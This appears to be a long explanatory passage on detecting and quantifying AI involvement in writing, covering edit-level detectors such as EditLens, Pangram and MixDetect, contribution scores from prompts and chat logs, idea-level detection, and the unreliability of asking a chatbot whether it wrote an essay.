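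Of the five models, Llama 2 had its lightest edits flagged most often. The detectors flagged 45% of them on average, compared with 25–32% for the newer models. Llama 2 may also have changed more than the researchers asked for. They discarded any polished version whose meaning had moved too far from the original, which left 1,152 of a possible 1,200 versions by GPT-4o but only 744 by Llama 2. Some of the remaining Llama 2 edits were probably not very minor either.

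The detectors were also poor at distinguishing minor polish from major polish. RoBERTa-large flagged 48% of the texts with minor polish and 52% of those with major polish. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the model was asked to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% when it was asked to change 75%. A teacher could therefore infer almost nothing from either detector's flag about how much the model had done.

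Saha and Feizi count the flags on minimally polished texts as false positives. Because a model had edited every one of these texts, the flags would be correct if a teacher banned all use of AI. They would be unjust if the teacher allowed it for proofreading.

These results date from February 2025, and newer versions have replaced the commercial detectors tested. Pangram has since rebuilt its detector to estimate how much a model edited a text.

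### How EditLens estimates the amount

Pangram's newer versions use the method of EditLens, a detector by Thai and colleagues, most of whom work for Pangram. To train it, they needed edited texts paired with their original drafts. For the drafts, they collected news, reviews, stories and educational web pages that people had written before language models were widely available. They then had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit these texts, using requests from a list of 303, such as "Make this more descriptive". They also had the models generate a counterpart to each human text from scratch. The training set contained 60,000 texts.

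The next step was to measure how far each edited text had moved from its draft. Thai and colleagues turned both versions into embeddings and calculated the cosine distance between them, *d*, which is 0 for identical texts and grows as the texts diverge. They then rescaled it:

score = (*d* − 0.03) ÷ (0.15 − 0.03)

Distances up to 0.03 score 0, meaning fully human, and distances of 0.15 or more score 1, meaning fully AI-generated. A distance of 0.09, halfway between them, scores 0.5. The researchers chose the lower cut-off by inspecting edits and judging which were too small to affect authorship. They chose the upper one because it best separated texts generated from scratch from the most heavily edited ones. A thorough enough AI rewrite of a person's draft therefore gets the same training label as a text that never had a human draft. That is a judgment about authorship, and others could reasonably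 draw the line elsewhere.

To check that the distances matched human judgement, Thai and colleagues gave 100 drafts, each with two edited versions, to three people with long experience of AI text and asked which version contained more AI editing. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With the distance treated as a fourth judge, alpha was 0.67 when ties were excluded and about 0.5 when they were included. The scale therefore roughly follows the judgement of experienced readers, but they would often disagree with it, or with each other, about two similar edits.

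The researchers then trained the detector, a version of the language model Mistral Small, to predict the score from the edited text without the draft. In the best version, the model assigns probabilities to four bands of editing, and the final score is the average of the bands' midpoints, weighted by those probabilities.

A detector trained this way can't reconstruct the draft. At best, it can give the average score of all the texts that read like the one in question. Suppose half of those texts are light edits with a true score of 0.2 and half are rewrites with a true score of 0.8. The best prediction is then 0.5, which is wrong for every text. The committee sentence from the first section is ambiguous in the same way, because a model could have produced it from a full draft or from three notes.

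### How well EditLens sorts texts

Setting one cut-off on the score gives a two-way detector, and the right cut-off depends on how much AI use is allowed. The researchers report F1, which combines precision and recall with equal weight. A teacher who forbids all AI must separate human texts from everything a model touched, and EditLens reached an F1 of 95.4 on this task. A teacher who allows AI editing must separate fully generated texts from all the others, and EditLens reached 94.1 on that one.

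Two cut-offs together give three classes. The table shows the F1 for each class and the average, as Thai and colleagues measured them.

| Detector | Human | AI-edited | AI-generated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 90.4 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| GPTZero | 77.3 | 50.9 | 89.8 | 72.7 |
| Pangram before version 3.0 | 76.4 | 43.2 | 89.0 | 69.5 |

EditLens had an advantage on the main test because its training texts came from the same sources and models. Its average fell to 86.6 on emails, which weren't in its training data, and to 85.0 on texts by a model it hadn't trained on. Both averages are still well above the other detectors' results on the main test.

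A later commercial version, Pangram 3.2, averaged 92.0 in tests by Pangram, with 87.6 for edited texts. It made no mistakes on the same human and fully generated texts when the edited ones were left out. If an advertisement gives only the second kind of result, a teacher can learn little from it about how the detector handles essays that students wrote and then polished with AI.

EditLens also tracks the amount of editing better than older detectors. On the polished texts from Saha and Feizi's study, its scores correlated at 0.80 with the edit distance between each draft and its polished version, compared with 0.62 for the older Pangram detector and 0.33 for Fast-DetectGPT.

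### Pangram's four categories

Pangram 3.0, which the company released in December 2025, sorts text into four categories. The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy* gives the company's figures for essays that people wrote without AI. Out of a million such essays, Pangram would label about 1,400 as lightly assisted by AI, 130 as moderately assisted and 64 as entirely generated, and it would recognise the rest as human. About one human essay in 630 would therefore get some AI label, usually the mildest. (The chance that a flagged essay really involved AI is a different number, which a later section works out.)

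These rates don't measure how often light AI editing is classified as moderate, or the reverse. Pangram concedes that the boundaries between categories are "more of an art than a science", and The Decoder notes that no precise definition separates light from moderate assistance. At the launch of 3.0, the free version showed lightly assisted text as "Human" and moderately assisted text as "AI-generated", so two essays with nearly the same amount of AI editing could get opposite verdicts.

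Pangram had ChatGPT edit a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro's books in three ways. Cleaning it up for a literary journal gave a score of 0.52 and the label "lightly edited". Making the language more vibrant gave 0.79, "moderately edited". Rewriting it in Ishiguro's style gave 0.89, "fully AI", even though ChatGPT started from a person's complete paragraph. The score isn't the percentage of words written by AI, since few people would call a text lightly edited if a model had written 52% of it.

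Translation is also hard to classify. Pangram counts it as light assistance, but a reviewer for ICLR, an AI conference, got mixed labels after writing reviews in Chinese and using a GPT model to help translate them. The reviewer reported that one was labelled lightly edited, two moderately edited and two heavily edited. Another reviewer, who had used a model to smooth their English, reported that all their reviews were labelled fully human. These are anecdotes, and the translating model may have done more than translate. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a "moderate" label proves a reviewer used AI for more than translation.

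Outsiders have mostly tested the easier question of whether Pangram flags human writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago audit of four detectors, came out before *Pangram 3.0*. According to The Decoder, the audit found that Pangram's rates of false positives and missed AI text were close to zero for medium and long texts. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* reports a smaller test of 278 student responses from before ChatGPT's release, all of which Pangram rated as human. That result is reassuring, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would still produce it about one time in sixteen.

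Results also depend on the detector's version. When Pangram released version 3.3, it acknowledged that its detector had recently been labeling some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Pangram 4 has since replaced version 3, which was due to remain available until 30 September 2026. The Decoder reports the company's claim that Pangram 4 wrongly flags about one human document in 24,000. A student who wants to contest an earlier result may be unable to repeat the test, so teachers should record the version, the date and the exact text when they run it.

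### Predicting which words a model changed

For every word, MixDetect, the detector by Bao and colleagues, predicts the probability that AI editing affected it and, if so, how large the change was. Unlike a single score for an essay, these predictions can show where the editing is. Averaging them over the text gives estimates of editing scope and editing intensity, the two measures calculated from a draft in the previous section. The researchers needed drafts only to train the detector.

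MixDetect scored an AUC of 0.885 at finding edited words. AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of edited words a detector catches against the share of unedited words it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen edited word gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unedited one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. MixDetect therefore ranks about one such pair in nine the wrong way round.

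That figure pools words from many texts, and some of the success may come from telling heavily edited texts from untouched ones. Finding the edited words inside one essay looks harder. On average precision, a different measure, MixDetect scored 0.835 with all the words pooled but 0.679 when Bao and colleagues calculated it within each text and averaged the results. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the share of edited words differs between texts, but a single highlighted phrase doesn't give a teacher proof of AI editing.

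MixDetect estimates scope better than intensity. For whole texts, its estimates had a correlation with the values from the drafts of 0.88 for scope and 0.64 for intensity. For individual replaced words, the correlation for intensity was only 0.38. This makes sense because a smooth phrase may be recognizable as a model's without showing whether it replaced a close synonym or a completely different idea. MixDetect ignores deleted words, as do the measures it estimates.

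The most convincing result comes from 86 sets of argumentative essays, each with a person's first draft, the person's revision and an AI edit. The average magnitude was 0.011 for both the drafts and the human revisions, but 0.594 for the AI edits. In every set, the AI edit scored higher than both human versions. MixDetect therefore responds to something specific to AI editing, and revising by hand should not raise a student's score.

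A version of MixDetect that was also trained on fully generated texts averaged an F1 of 91.6 when sorting whole texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. Bao and colleagues report 88.1 for EditLens, but they used a small, openly available version. The large version scored 90.4 in Thai and colleagues' own test. On emails, MixDetect and EditLens are practically equal, at 86.5 and 86.6. The reason to prefer MixDetect is its word-level detail, if that detail is good enough for the purpose.

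### Editing isn't a weaker form of generation

EditLens puts all texts on a single scale, with human writing at 0, generated text at 1 and edited text in between. In August 2026, Shan and colleagues tested whether style changes in the same way, so that the more a model edits an essay, the more it reads like one the model wrote. They measured 14 features of style, such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary, in human texts, texts that eight models had generated, and the 273,420 edited texts behind the previous section's edit ratios.

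Generated text has a fairly consistent style. Its vocabulary is about two standard deviations more varied than the human average, and its entropy, which here means how evenly it spreads its word use, is about one standard deviation higher.

Editing, by contrast, made vocabulary only slightly more varied than in the writer's draft, and it lowered entropy overall. The largest effect was on lexical density, the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs, rather than words like "of" and "the". Density fell sharply and consistently, but it contributes little to telling generated text from human text. The editing models also differed from each other; GPT-OSS 120B, for instance, raised entropy.

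Shan and colleagues then built a simple classifier from the 14 features and compared it with an open version of EditLens. The table gives the AUC for each pair of classes.

| Texts to tell apart | Style features | EditLens | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-generated | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI-edited and AI-generated | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Human and AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

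The style features are very good at distinguishing AI-edited text from text generated from scratch, but much worse at detecting whether a model edited a text at all. EditLens has the opposite strengths. It is therefore the better choice for checking whether a student had any AI help, while the style features are better for someone who accepts editing and worries only about generated essays. Combining the two works best for identifying generated essays, but is slightly worse than EditLens alone for detecting any AI help.

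Shan and colleagues measured the drop in lexical density against each writer's own draft. Writers differ a good deal in how densely they write, so a detector without the draft probably can't tell an edited text from the work of someone who usually writes with low lexical density. This could explain why the AUC is only 0.80 even though the drop is large.

EditLens's weaker result on edited and generated text probably stems from its training labels. Most of the edits in this study were heavy, and EditLens was trained to label a heavy enough rewrite as fully AI-generated, which would count as an error here. The comparison did favor EditLens in one respect, because the editing requests came from its own list.

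Three openly available models did all the editing, so edits by ChatGPT or Claude may leave different traces. The style of generated text is also already getting harder to recognise. Classification based on the features was correct for over 90% of texts from most of the eight generating models, but for only 79% from GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5.4 mini and 82% from Gemini 3 Flash.

The open version of EditLens caught 91% of AI-edited texts at a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of human texts. If 200 students in a course all wrote an assignment without AI, it would wrongly flag about ten of them.

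### Who wrote the first version

A middling score is also ambiguous because it can come from a person's draft that a model edited or a model's draft that a person edited. When human experts revised AI-generated texts, the average EditLens score fell by 0.33, and scores fell for 89% of the texts. Amazon's rule for self-published books treats edited human drafts and edited AI drafts as opposites, even though they may get the same score.

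PAN, a series of competitions in identifying authorship, took on this problem in 2025. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, describe a contest to sort texts into six classes:

- human-written
- human-written, then polished by a model
- model-written, then disguised by a model as human writing
- begun by a person and continued by a model
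- deeply mixed, with some parts by each
- model-written, then edited by a person

Twenty-two teams submitted predictions for 140,756 test texts, many of them student essays and peer reviews. The best system reached an average F1 of 0.65, against 0.48 for the organisers' baseline. In the same year's contest to separate human from AI text, the best score was 0.99.

The six-way task was deliberately hard, because the test texts came from sources and models missing from the training data. The baseline scored 0.61 on the development texts but only 0.48 on the test texts. The training data was also very uneven. Only 1,368 of the 288,918 examples were model-written texts that a person had edited. Newer systems would probably do better with more balanced data. Even so, it is much harder to recover a history like "begun by a person and continued by a model" than to detect that AI was used.

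Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, reduce the problem to four classes, according to who created a text and who edited it. They argue that two or three classes are too few because a person's text polished by a model and a model's text disguised as human often have different consequences under a policy. Their detector, RACE, looks for signs of the creator in how the parts of the argument relate to each other, and for signs of the editor in the style of short passages. It outperformed 12 other detectors with few false alarms. The approach is sensible because light editing changes phrasing more than structure, but a model that reorganises a person's essay could obscure the signs of who created it.

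### Ideas and permission

None of these detectors can determine who had the ideas. Pangram acknowledges that its product "cannot infer where an idea came from". In the first section's example, the student who typed an essay around a model's thesis should score near 0, and the student who dictated to the model may score near 1.

A low score doesn't guarantee that the edit preserved the writer's claims, either. If an edit reversed an essay's conclusion but kept the distance from the draft below 0.03, the result would be labeled fully human in EditLens's training data.

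A score also doesn't show whether the editing was allowed, since that depends on the course. A student might get a middling score by accepting every suggestion from a spellchecker the university recommends, if the tool does more than check spelling. The detector has no information about the assignment, the course's rules or what the student asked the tool to do.

Developers of these tools give similar warnings. Bao and colleagues say MixDetect shouldn't be the sole basis for decisions about misconduct. Pangram says nobody should use its open models to enforce any AI policy, though it sells its commercial detector as the more accurate alternative. A high score is reason enough to ask a student for the draft or the chat. If the student produces a complete draft from before the model's edits, comparing it with the final text gives much better evidence than the score.

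## Finding out who supplied the ideas

Suppose a student asks a model for three arguments against a tariff and then types the essay herself. Neither a draft comparison nor a detector of wording such as EditLens will show where the arguments came from. A teacher could look at what she asked for, at the conversation that followed, or at how far the essay goes beyond what a model would write for anyone. Researchers have built a measure on each. The measures define a contribution differently, so the same writer can score well on one and badly on another.

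### How well the prompt predicts the text

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a person's request helps a language model predict the finished text. The more the request helps, the more of the text's information the paper attributes to the person rather than the AI.

They measure this with *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a piece of text. In "Disagreement over costs has led the committee to postpone its vote", a model might give "costs" a probability of 2% after the first two words, which is a surprisal of 3.9. If it has also seen the writer's notes, which mention costs, the probability might rise to 60% and the surprisal fall to 0.5. Adding up the surprisal of every token gives a total for the whole text *y*: I(y) without the prompt *x*, and I(y|x) with it. The score is:

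φ = 1 − I(y|x) ÷ I(y)

If a text has 100 units of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it, φ is 1 − 40 ÷ 100, or 0.6. The prompt accounts for 60% of the surprisal, and Xie and colleagues treat that as the person's share.

To test the score, the researchers collected 2,000 each of news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. Models then wrote new versions of these texts. They were given the full text to polish, a summary, the title or (except for poems) only the subject. In the main tests, which used two openly available models, scores for every kind of text generally fell as the models were given less of the original.

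The researchers also showed people 1,500 pairs of examples and asked which in each pair involved more human contribution. The score matched their choices on 96% of the pairs. This slightly overstates its accuracy, because the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements were in pairs that differed by less than 0.2. The score can rank a polished draft above an essay from a one-line request, but this test doesn't show that a text scoring 0.62 involved more human contribution than one scoring 0.58.

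The score can also work when the writing model's probabilities are secret. Xie and colleagues used Llama-3 to score real ChatGPT conversations, where one editing request scored 93% human and one creative writing request scored 16%. They warn that the score measures informational contribution, which people shouldn't equate with creativity or originality.

### The same articles at 85% and 15%

Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) argue in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* that these tests couldn't have exposed the score's main weakness. A summary contains both more information and more of the person's ideas than a title does, so a score that measured only how much of the text the model could copy from the prompt would also pass. A proper test of validity has to change the amount of information while keeping the person's contribution the same.

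The researchers used news articles containing codes that added no event, claim or argument to the story. They scored each article twice, leaving its text unchanged, once with the codes in the recorded prompt and once without them. Articles by the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 85% human when the record included the codes and 15% when it didn't. Across seven models, the average difference ranged from 51 to 84 points. A company with the complete log and a teacher who saw only part of it would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same article.

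A text's score is the average of the scores for its parts, weighted by surprisal. A model's fluent prose has about one unit of surprisal per token, while a random string has several. Suppose the prose of an article has 400 units and scores 0.40, and some serial numbers that also appear in the prompt have 100 units and score 0.95. The whole article then scores 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.51, even if the serial numbers fill only one line. In articles by one of the models, eight short strings had about half the surprisal of some 200 words. An essay's thesis can have very little effect on the score if it uses common words.

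Xie and colleagues also have a version that works without the prompt and estimates the minimum a person must have contributed. The estimate depends only on the text's average surprisal, so unusual strings raise it whether a person or the AI supplied them. Adding the codes raised the average from 0.36 to 0.68.

Names, dates, quotations and technical terms can distort the score in an ordinary essay too. Leaving them out wouldn't solve this, because in a lab report the measurements may be the student's most important contribution. However, the codes didn't inflate the score when the person had supplied a complete draft, and in a small pilot, subtler changes of vocabulary had little or no effect. The score is probably still useful for a rough ranking. Anyone who reports it as a percentage should also report which words produced it, as Amin and colleagues recommend, so that a teacher can see whether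 a score of 80% comes from arguments or from a list of names.

### Where the prompt came from

Even a perfect score would not show who wrote the prompt. Suppose two students submit the same essay and the same prompt, a paragraph with a thesis and three arguments. One student worked out the arguments, while the other copied the paragraph from a different model. Their transcripts are identical, so any method that uses only the transcript must give them the same score. If the first student's true contribution is 0.8 and the second's is 0, the best compromise is 0.4, which is wrong by 0.4 for both.

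Amin and colleagues prove in general that the worst-case error is at least half the difference between the largest and smallest contributions that could have produced the transcript. A detailed, thoughtful prompt therefore leaves the most room for error, because the writer could have contributed either a great deal or nothing.

A more capable model can't remove this limit, because the missing fact isn't in the evidence. It can learn which history is more common and be right on average, as the researchers accept, but that doesn't settle an individual student's case. The problem can also arise without any cheating. Templates, passages from a search and a system's hidden instructions can all end up in the recorded prompt, and the score counts them as the person's contribution. To find out whether the student wrote the paragraph, a teacher would need something from before the prompt, such as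 notes or an earlier chat.

### Subtracting what a model would write anyway

Sharma and colleagues developed the Value Over Language Model method at Cornell. It compares a finished text with what a model writes from the task description alone, and it doesn't need the prompt or the chat. The name comes from value over replacement player, a baseball statistic that rates players against someone a team could hire at minimal cost.

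Their main example is a peer reviewer who reads a paper and finds that a proof fails when *n* = 2, that the old and new methods were run with different learning rates, and that a closely related result is missing. She gives these points to a model, which writes the full review. A detector would probably flag the review, but she found the flaws, which is what a journal or conference needs from a reviewer.

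The method works as follows:

1. A model writes a reference text from the task description, such as a headline or an essay question.
2. The model reduces both the submitted text and the reference text to lists of facts. Each fact has a fixed form (who did what, with any number, date or quotation), so that little of the original phrasing survives.
3. The model rebuilds both texts from their lists. A program then calculates the average surprisal per token of each rebuilt text, given only the task description.
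4. If the submitted text still has significantly higher surprisal than the reference, the program removes some facts from both lists and repeats the third step.

The score is the share of facts that the program has removed by the time the difference disappears. A score of 0 means the submitted text never stood out from the reference.

A news article about Venezuela's detention of six military and police officials scored 0.7. In one run, the program removed the names of two detained men and a daughter's demand to know where her father was, among other facts. The facts it kept included the six arrests, which were in the headline, and President Maduro's denial that he held political prisoners, which a model could have guessed. An editor may find such a list more useful than the score, because she can ask the writer where the unexpected facts came from.

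### News, essays and reviews

Sharma and colleagues scored 100 human-written news articles and 100 that a model generated from the same headlines. The median score was 0.7 for the human articles and 0.0 for the generated ones.

Rewording made little difference to the scores. When the researchers pooled the articles and scored them as a collection, the human articles scored 1.0, as did versions that a model had cut down to bullet points and expanded again. Versions that the model had translated into Korean and back scored 0.9. A model can therefore replace the wording of a text without hiding the person's contribution.

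Articles that another model, Qwen, generated from the headlines scored 0.5 on the same pooled test, although no person had contributed any facts to them. Generated articles disguised with a paraphrasing tool scored 0.6. These scores partly reflect traces of style that survive the extraction. Stricter extraction cut the difference between the disguised articles and the measuring model's own by 72%. Different models may also include different facts for the same headline. A middling score could therefore mean only that the writer used a different model from the measuring one.

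The score also depends on the order in which the program removes facts. The Venezuela article scored 0.7 when the program removed the most surprising facts first, but 1.0 when it worked backwards from the end of the list. Across all the human articles, the two procedures produced only loosely similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.27, where 1 means identical rankings.

The evidence is thinner for essays and reviews, and it is weakest for reviews, the case that best explains why anyone would want the method. The researchers tested 200 school essays and 200 reviews from the AI conference ICLR, but they report average curves for each group instead of scores for individual texts. With stricter extraction, the essays followed much the same pattern as the news. Their scores were lower, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to school students using fewer little-known facts. For the reviews, they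 report results only from a simple extraction method that keeps some of the original wording. The measuring model's own reviews stood out from all the others, but that could reflect style as much as ideas.

*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) examined the reviewer's case sentence by sentence. The researchers gave three models 12,660 reviews that people had written before 2022. The models either polished the original review or expanded a few criticisms, quoted word for word from it, into a full review. GPT-4o then judged whether the point of each sentence followed fully, partly or not at all from what the person had supplied.

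| Model and task | Person's point | Mixed | Model's point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, polishing | 90.6% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| Gemini, polishing | 82.2% | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek, polishing | 84.2% | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, expanding | 26.8% | 68.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini, expanding | 22.5% | 70.1% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek, expanding | 6.8% | 86.0% | 4.8% |

(The rows don't add up to 100% because some of GPT-4o's judgements were unusable.)

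When the models expanded a reviewer's criticisms, they seldom added a completely new one, but they took most of the existing ones further than the reviewer had. For example, she might write that the two methods used different learning rates, and the model might add that this makes the reported improvement impossible to interpret. That conclusion is partly hers, so neither "human" nor "AI" is an accurate label for it, and she should check that she agrees with it before signing the review.

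Zou and colleagues also trained a detector to make the same three-way judgement from the paper and the review, without the reviewer's notes. Its F1 was 92–94 on the original test sentences but only 66–68 after GPT-4o rewrote the AI-written ones in a plain, uniform style, so much of its accuracy had come from the wording rather than the ideas.

### Ordinary ideas

If a student works out for herself that a longer school day would leave less time for sport, the Cornell method gives her little or no credit for the idea, because any model would produce the same argument. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can write texts whose ideas score low, and say that nobody should use a score as proof of authorship or grounds for a penalty.

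This could affect a large share of honest work. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o classify reviewers' points by what someone would need to know to make them. Of the points people made, 18% were generic to the field and 22% were already explicit in the paper, so about two in five required no knowledge that a model with the paper would lack. The same was true of 83% of the models' points. People drew on outside knowledge more often (28% against 3%), and those points should stand out, but people's ordinary points were just as much their own work.

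Some contributions get too much credit and others too little. In the library column, the nine-mile distance to the next library should get a lot of credit because a model couldn't predict it from the topic, although anyone can look it up. The columnist may have learned from months of volunteering that schoolchildren use the library most, but she would get almost no credit for that claim because it is easy to predict.

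The method therefore measures what a text adds to a model's default answer. This is useful to an opinion editor, or to a conference that already gives authors an AI-generated review and wants human reviewers to find something else. It is the wrong measure for a teacher who wants students to reason their way to a known answer, because a correct answer to a textbook question should be predictable.

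The default answer also changes as models improve. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A current model could supply more of the facts in a news article from its training or a web search, so the same article would probably score lower today.

### Judging ideas from an outline

*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to recognise AI ideas directly. The researchers had models turn a million web documents into outlines, then paraphrase the outlines to remove the original wording. The detector learned to predict from the outline alone whether Pangram had labelled the document as human or AI. These labels describe who wrote the prose, so the researchers had to assume the ideas in each document came from the same source as the prose.

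In tests on AI-written documents based on increasingly detailed human plans, IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents when the plan gave only the topic, but only 7% when it was a full outline. The largest drop came when the plans began to specify content as well as structure. This suggests that a writer who specifies only structure, such as "an opening, two arguments and a reply to an objection", leaves most of the ideas to the model.

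The opposite test used human prose built on AI ideas, like an essay that a student types around a model's thesis. Seventeen computer scientists wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-generated ones. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the stories as AI, while Pangram 4, which judges the prose, flagged 8%. Most of the stories that IdeaLens missed had speculative or fantasy elements, and the writers had generally added their own events or details. It is a little harsh to call these misses errors, since the stories did contain human ideas. IdeaLens can only label a story "human" or "AI", which the researchers concede works poorly for mixed ideas.

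IdeaLens also flagged the ideas in Stanley Druckenmiller's *Wall Street Journal* piece, which his editor had defended as Druckenmiller's original argument. Rajendhran and colleagues stress that this is a prediction, not direct evidence of how he wrote it. In their tests, IdeaLens wrongly flagged about 5% of texts in which a model had reworded a person's ideas. The result would justify asking to see his notes, but it doesn't prove that a model supplied the ideas.

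General-purpose models can attempt the same judgement without special training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas in 97% of 860 documents and the source of the prose in 94%. But most of the collections behind the study pair fully human texts with fully AI ones. The ideas and prose in each of these texts have the same source, so a model can identify who supplied the ideas by recognising who wrote the prose. The overall figure is therefore weak evidence about the student with the borrowed thesis.

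### Tracing decisions through a conversation

If the chat was saved, a teacher doesn't have to infer so much from the finished text. CoTrace, the tool Kim and colleagues used on the 638 conversation logs discussed in the first section, traces each decision to the messages that led to it.

A language model first divides the conversation into small actions, such as asking, suggesting or drafting, and identifies what the participants are trying to produce. It then lists the *requirements*, which are conditions the result must meet that can be checked with a yes or no. For each requirement, it judges which actions influenced it and how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 5. Direct influence, such as stating the requirement, scores 4 or 5, and indirect influence scores 1 to 3.

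Suppose the library columnist is planning her column with a model, and it asks whether any figures weaken her argument. She replies that the column must acknowledge the fall in Sunday visits, a requirement she set but the model's question prompted. If her reply scores 5 and the question scores 3, she gets 5 ÷ 8, or 63%, of the credit. CoTrace adds up these scores for each participant, separately for shaping the goals and for carrying them out.

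Models rarely set the overall aim and did only 11–26% of the goal-shaping, but they introduced a larger share of the specific requirements: about a third in the academic writing chats, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. A writer can therefore decide what a text is for while the model supplies many of the requirements the text has to meet.

Some of the requirements that users set also began with the model. Kim and colleagues examined 30 user requirements that a model had indirectly influenced. In 18 of them, the user was asking for a change or addition to something the model had supplied, such as a draft or a plan. Vague instructions leave even more for the model to decide. In simulations where models also played the users, the assistant's share of requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated users could express their wishes as loose hints.

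But counting requirements can miss ideas that came from a model. Kim and colleagues' instructions for extracting requirements exclude "content itself" and advice, so arguments that a model supplies for an essay count mainly as carrying out the request. The models' share of the ideas could therefore be much higher than 11–26%. A teacher who cares about arguments can do a simpler check by hand, listing the essay's main claims and finding the first message in which each one appears.

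CoTrace's averages are more reliable than its verdict on any one conversation. One of the researchers checked samples by hand and found that 92% of the requirements and 95% of the influence labels were valid. Six of the nine wrong labels credited the wrong party, in some cases the user, who had stated a broad goal while the model worked out the specifics. The results also depend on which model does the judging. The actions that GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet linked to matching requirements overlapped by 70%, compared with only 28% for GPT-5.2 and a small Llama model.

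Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 30% of the labelled items and still found that people did most of the goal-shaping. Many such errors cancel out over hundreds of logs, but a single misattributed thesis could completely change the result for one student's log. CoTrace is also subject to the limit that Amin and colleagues proved, because a paragraph the student pasted in from another chat looks like the student's own message.

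### Ten people and two graders

Kim and colleagues asked ten frequent AI users to plan a trip with a model and rate each side's contribution from 1 to 5. The participants then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their own conversation and rated the contributions again.

| Contribution | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| Own part in carrying out the task | −1.8 |
| Model's part in carrying out the task | +0.5 |
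| Own part in shaping the goals | +0.2 |
| Model's part in shaping the goals | −0.4 |

The shift of nearly two points reported in the paper's summary was in how much of the execution people thought they had done. On average, their view of who had shaped the goals hardly changed. Individual ratings changed more, some rising and some falling, by 1.0 point for the person's own part and 1.6 for the model's.

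Nine of the ten participants said the analysis had shown them something new. One agreed with the final plan but realised that "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Another objected that CoTrace had missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items" the model had offered. This complaint is fair and applies to all three measures. A writer who rejects nine of a model's suggestions and keeps the best one has used judgement, but the result may look the same as if she had accepted the first suggestion.

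The study doesn't prove that the second ratings were more accurate. The participants had just seen CoTrace's numbers and may have moved their own towards them, as the researchers acknowledge. There was also no comparison group that reread the chat without the analysis, which might have changed people's minds by itself. (A later section covers how well writers remember who wrote what.)

In a smaller trial, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants read the chat logs of two students who had done the same assignment. Each grader estimated how much each student had relied on the model, first from the raw logs and then with CoTrace. The graders changed three of the four estimates and said CoTrace let them find the relevant parts of a long log faster. They saw broadly similar patterns in how the students had used the model, but one gave the first student a mark of 0 and the other left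 the mark at 100.

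## Asking a model whether it wrote a text

A teacher who has the essay but not the chat log may paste the essay into ChatGPT and ask, "Did you write this?" The reply isn't evidence of where the essay came from, even if it sounds well informed.

When a teacher pastes a student's essay into ChatGPT and asks whether ChatGPT wrote it, the model receives the essay and the question. It doesn't search a record of its past output, and the input doesn't include any conversation the student had with ChatGPT, so the model can only base its answer on how the essay reads. Some chatbots can draw on a user's earlier chats, but those would be the teacher's chats.

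*Self-recognition* is a model's ability to tell whether it produced a text it is shown. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, calls this recognition "amnesic". The model can't remember writing the text the way a person may remember painting a picture, so it has to rely on statistical regularities in the text. Even a correct "yes" therefore means only that the text resembles the model's writing.

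The question is also ambiguous for co-written text. If a model only corrected the commas, it produced every word but chose hardly any of them, so both "yes" and "no" would be partly right.

### An agriculture class in Texas

In 2023, Jared Mumm, who taught animal science at Texas A&M University–Commerce, suspected that students in his course had used ChatGPT. Inside Higher Ed reported that he copied their writing into ChatGPT and asked the chatbot whether it had written the text. ChatGPT evidently answered yes for at least some of the essays, because Mumm refused to grade the work. He told the class that everyone would receive an X, for "incomplete", and that anyone he found guilty would get a zero.

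One person told a magazine that Texas A&M University-Commerce was withholding their fiancée's diploma, although she had never heard of ChatGPT. The university said in a statement that nobody had failed the class or been barred from graduating. Some students had a temporary grade of X, or incomplete, while they and Mumm worked out how much of their assignments, if any, AI had written. Both accounts could be true, because an incomplete grade could delay a diploma without preventing graduation.

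By the time of the statement, the university had cleared several students and issued their grades. One student had admitted using ChatGPT, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment. The admission doesn't show that Mumm's method worked, because a test that flags everyone will also flag those who did use ChatGPT. Agreeing to a new assignment isn't a confession either, since a student who is about to graduate might well prefer another essay to a long dispute.

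### Ten models and a 90% baseline

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, put Mumm's question to ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, explanations and opinion essays. Each model then judged the texts from all ten models, with no record of having written any of them.

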